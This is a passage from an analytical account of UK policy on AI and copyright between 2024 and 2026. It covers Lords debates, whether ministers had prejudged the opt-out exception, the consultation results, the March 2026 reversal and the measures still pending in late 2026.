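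Forsyth then asked why the government would not at least take an optional power to use later. Jones answered that "the powers we already have are sufficient" to make the regulations once the work was finished, according to Westminster Brief. This was her weakest answer. An optional power would not have prejudged anything, because ministers could have left it unused. She did not say which existing powers she meant. She had also spent several weeks promising future legislation, which ministers would not have needed for transparency rules if their existing powers were sufficient.

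Berkeley withdrew his amendment without a vote, saying that "enough probably is enough". The Lords accepted the Commons wording, and the Bill became law on 19 June 2025. The government had until 18 December to report progress and until 18 March 2026 to publish the impact assessment and the report.

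## Whether the government had already chosen

Jones could fairly tell peers not to prejudge the consultation only if ministers had not prejudged it themselves, and many of her opponents thought they had. They accused ministers of having a preference, having already decided to act on it, and being unwilling to change their minds whatever responses they received. Ministers had announced their preference, so nobody disputed that they had one. It is harder to establish whether they had already decided to act on it, and they did not formally drop it until six months after Jones left office.

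### Evidence of a settled direction

The critics' best evidence was the consultation paper, parts of which ministers had written as if only the details were undecided. But ministers had made the proposed copyright exception depend on effective transparency and a workable opt-out, so any decision they had made was conditional.

The government could announce a preference and still consult genuinely. Its rules on regulation provide for officials to assess the options before ministers announce a favourite, and the government said in its March 2026 impact assessment that it had followed them. Naming a preference also gives respondents something definite to criticise, though people who dislike it may conclude that ministers have stopped listening.

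The AI Opportunities Action Plan strengthened that suspicion. In November 2024 Jones had told peers that the plan would set out "a road map for government", according to UK Parliament. The plan appeared in January, when the consultation still had more than five weeks to run. Clifford recommended that Britain's data mining rules be at least as competitive as the EU's, which was hard to reconcile with leaving the law alone or with compulsory licensing. The remaining two options were exceptions to copyright, and the government already preferred one of them. However, Clifford was an adviser, so his recommendation is evidence of the pressure on ministers rather than of what they had decided.

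Forsyth made a more serious charge on 2 June 2025, but offered no evidence for it. He told peers it looked to him as though "crony capitalism" and the government had "got into bed together", with ministers giving away copyright in return for data centres.

Critics also pointed out that the government had no full impact assessment, which Jones acknowledged on 11 June. Ministers had therefore chosen a preferred option without knowing what any of the options would cost. But a full assessment normally comes later, with the legislation, so its absence does not show that they had already decided.

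Ministers had gone further towards deciding another question, whether to change the law at all. On 22 May Kyle told MPs that existing copyright law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose", and promised comprehensive legislation, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). On 2 June Jones spoke of the "subsequent regulatory change" that would follow the consultation. Officials were still working through the responses, but ministers had all but ruled out option 0, doing nothing. Their opponents had little reason to object, since most of them also wanted legislation, though of a different kind.

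### From a preferred option to an open mind

On 12 May Jones told peers that ministers would focus on what worked rather than on any preferred option. This moved the government somewhat away from the opt-out, but ten days later MPs were still asking whether ministers had dropped it.

In reply, Kyle said he regretted that the consultation had collided with the Data Bill. He also regretted that, because he had indicated a preference, "it appeared to some that I had taken a side" before everyone felt heard. A Labour MP then asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned the opt-out. Kyle said he had gone into the consultation believing that opting out could bring both sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case".

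Kyle did not say that he had abandoned the preference for an opt-out. He regretted only how the preference had looked, and he conceded that the opt-out would not produce agreement but not that it was bad policy. Still, the hope of agreement had been a large part of the case for it. Since neither side accepted the compromise, it had to be defended on its merits, and Kyle did not try to do that.

On 2 June Jones relayed Kyle's regret to the Lords. According to UK Parliament, she said that the government "appeared to have prematurely taken a side", then that "the Government have an open mind about the outcome of the consultation". She did not repeat Kyle's more important admission about the opt-out in that speech. Bryant read it out to MPs the next day, adding that ministers had started with a preferred option but had "heard the reaction to that", according to Hansard. Kidron was more critical,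 saying that so many people had thought the proposals partisan that "even Ministers had to backtrack".

Jones and Kidron could both have been right, because Jones was describing the government's attitude in June and Kidron was describing how it had changed since December. But the timing of Kyle's admission was awkward for Jones, because he had lost faith in the opt-out as a compromise before officials had finished analysing the responses, while she was telling peers that nobody could draw conclusions until they had. If ministers already knew enough to doubt their own proposal, peers could reasonably ask why they did not know enough to commit to a transparency duty. Her best reply would have been that drafting such a duty required more evidence than doubting the opt-out did.

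By 11 June she was presenting the change as a concession. She said the government had compromised by "recognising concerns about the preferred option" and about the missing impact assessment, and by promising a report with a full assessment (UK Parliament). Ministers were now committed to producing the report and the assessment. Recognising concerns did not commit them to anything, although it made the opt-out harder to revive.

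### What the respondents wanted

The UK government published its statutory progress statement on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline. The *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) says that a team of about 80 officials read the responses without using AI. Among online survey respondents, 88 per cent supported compulsory licensing and 7 per cent preferred no change. Only 3 per cent chose the government's own option, the exception with an opt-out, and 0.5 per cent chose a broad exception.

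Three months later, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave figures that included emailed replies. Support for compulsory licensing fell to 81 per cent and support for no change rose to 10 per cent, while the opt-out stayed at 3 per cent.

These percentages partly reflect who took part. Creators and their organisations sent most of the responses, and over 3,000 people used template answers that campaigners and other organisations had circulated. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. The consultation's result did not bind ministers, who could have proceeded against such a majority if they had good reasons.

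Many AI companies did not want the opt-out either, which was the bigger problem for ministers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, all supported the broad exception. Google backed a modified opt-out, and the trade body techUK said some of its members regarded the government's option as the "minimum bar necessary". Several developers argued that if opting out were easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would hardly matter. Creators feared that opting out would be so difficult that few would manage it, leaving them in effect with the broad exception. The UK government said it could not forecast which would happen. A better opt-out tool would have pleased creators but made the exception less useful to developers, which is why Kyle's compromise was so hard to save with better technology.

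Bryant had warned MPs in June not to presume they knew what was in the responses, because they were "much more diverse" than people thought. The presumption proved correct about which of the four options respondents preferred, but Bryant was closer to the truth on the detail. Many people who chose compulsory licensing were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, chiefly through transparency, so their views were similar to those of people who chose no change. More than 90 per cent of respondents agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material, but developers wanted to give general descriptions, while many creators wanted to be able to identify individual works.

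### The change of position in March 2026

On 13 January 2026 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as science secretary, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Nandy said "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model", according to the committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), and that the government had no workable opt-out proposal on the table. Kendall called the moment a "genuine reset". Neither minister would rule out a broad exception, as Australia had, when the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, asked.

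Nandy also told the committee that opt-outs had raised problems that ministers "had not anticipated or fully understood" before they consulted. That is some evidence that the consultation taught them something, but the government had already described the failings of robots.txt in its consultation paper, and peers had explained most of the other practical problems by the end of January 2025. When ministers announced their preference for an opt-out system, they did not yet know how to build one.

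The committee published its own report on 6 March. It urged ministers to rule out a new exception for data mining and to strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement under existing law, according to Out-Law's *Drop plans for AI-related copyright exception, UK ministers urged* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes this as a "licensing-first" approach, with disclosure rules more detailed than the summaries the EU requires. The committee blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), and did not share Kyle's view that copyright law was unfit for purpose.

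On 18 March, the last day the act allowed, Kendall published the government's report and impact assessment. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), she said the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out and that "the Government no longer has a preferred option".

She had withdrawn the preference without ruling out the opt-out. The UK government's report said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and that the government would not take forward an exception without one "at this time". The government also declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, which had been the most far-reaching part of the licensing option. It would gather evidence on narrower exceptions, such as one that let scientists use AI to analyse papers they had lawful access to but did not let anyone train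 a music generator on songs. This left option 0 in place by default, although the government had argued against it in 2024.

Ministers gave three reasons for the change: the strength of opposition, the gaps in the evidence, and the speed of developments in AI and in other countries. Only the first clearly came from what people had told them.

The impact assessment did little to fill the gaps. The UK government put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and did not recommend one. Some of the evidence it collected nevertheless bears on the original case for the opt-out, which had rested on bringing AI training to Britain:

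- British companies' share of the world's "notable" AI models had fallen from around 11 per cent in 2010–14 to about 3 per cent in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. The government thought copyright was probably a barrier, but said computing power and energy costs might also explain the fall.
- About one in three AI start-ups was reportedly considering leaving the UK. Over 25 per cent gave funding or access to a larger market as the reason, and over 10 per cent gave regulation.
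- Around 1 per cent of businesses said that legal risks related to copyright were stopping or delaying their use of AI.
- Content companies with British parents signed about 14 major licensing deals in 2024, all with just four American AI companies.

None of this proves that an exception would have failed, and a company put off by copyright law in 2015 might never have appeared in the figures. But this evidence is weak support for a policy whose main attraction was economic. The government concluded in the accompanying report that an opt-out exception might not determine where many AI firms chose to train their models.

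In November 2025 the High Court decided Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, had argued among other things that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained abroad, was an illegal import. The court held that an AI model trained in another country could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced a copy of a protected work. It found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. A copyright owner therefore gains little from showing that a developer copied a picture overseas, unless the model still in some sense contains the picture. The case was under appeal in March 2026, and ministers chose to leave this area of law to the courts.

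### What the retreat says about 2024

The change of position disproves the claim that ministers could not be persuaded, but it does not show that they were undecided in December 2024, because governments often settle on a policy and then drop it when they meet resistance. A national newspaper campaign, five defeats in the Lords and the appointment of a new science secretary all came between December 2024 and the change, and any of them might have swayed a government that had fully intended to go ahead.

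Nandy and Kendall regretted announcing a preference, but neither admitted to a hidden decision, so critics cannot treat Nandy's "mistake" as a confession either. Official advice to ministers from the autumn of 2024 would be better evidence than anything they said afterwards. From what the government has published, it seems most likely that ministers had decided to change the law, expected to do it through an opt-out if they could make one work, and had not thought hard about what to do if they could not.

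Even the government's intention to change the law weakened. Jones had told peers on 11 June 2025 that the report would contain proposals to protect copyright holders "via transparency, enforcement and remuneration". Nandy told the Lords committee in January that ministers had committed to introducing transparency requirements. Two months later the government proposed to develop best practice on transparency with industry, do further work on obstacles to enforcement, and not intervene in the licensing market for now. It mentioned transparency legislation only as a future possibility.

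### The position by late 2026

The government told the Lords committee on 15 May 2026 that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that Keeley was pleased the government had confirmed it no longer preferred an opt-out.

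*Protect creators' rights*, a public petition by Phelan, again sought the transparency duty that Kidron had proposed. It asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they had used in enough detail for creators to find their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond. On 27 August, the government said it was considering what developers could reasonably provide and would look at proposals including a statutory duty. This was close to what Jones had told peers in May 2025, but the government had since read the consultation responses and published the report she had asked peers to wait for.

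By October it was unclear which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. Ministers had reorganised their departments, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade responded to the petition. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask who was responsible and what had happened to the measures Kendall had promised in March (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

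| Measure promised in March 2026 | Timetable | Position at the latest date known |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness | Summer 2026 | The government had missed the date, and Dinenage was asking on 13 October when it would begin |
| Taskforce on labels for AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | Dinenage was asking on 13 October what progress ministers had made in setting it up |
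| Review of how creators can control their work online, including transparency | None given | Work was continuing on 27 August, and the government had not published the review by 13 October |
| Working group on licensing for independent and smaller creative organisations | None given | The government said on 27 August that it was establishing the group |

None of the four would by itself change copyright law or require developers to disclose anything. Dinenage told Murray that many in the creative industries had been relieved in March, but that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take. She asked him to reply by 30 October.
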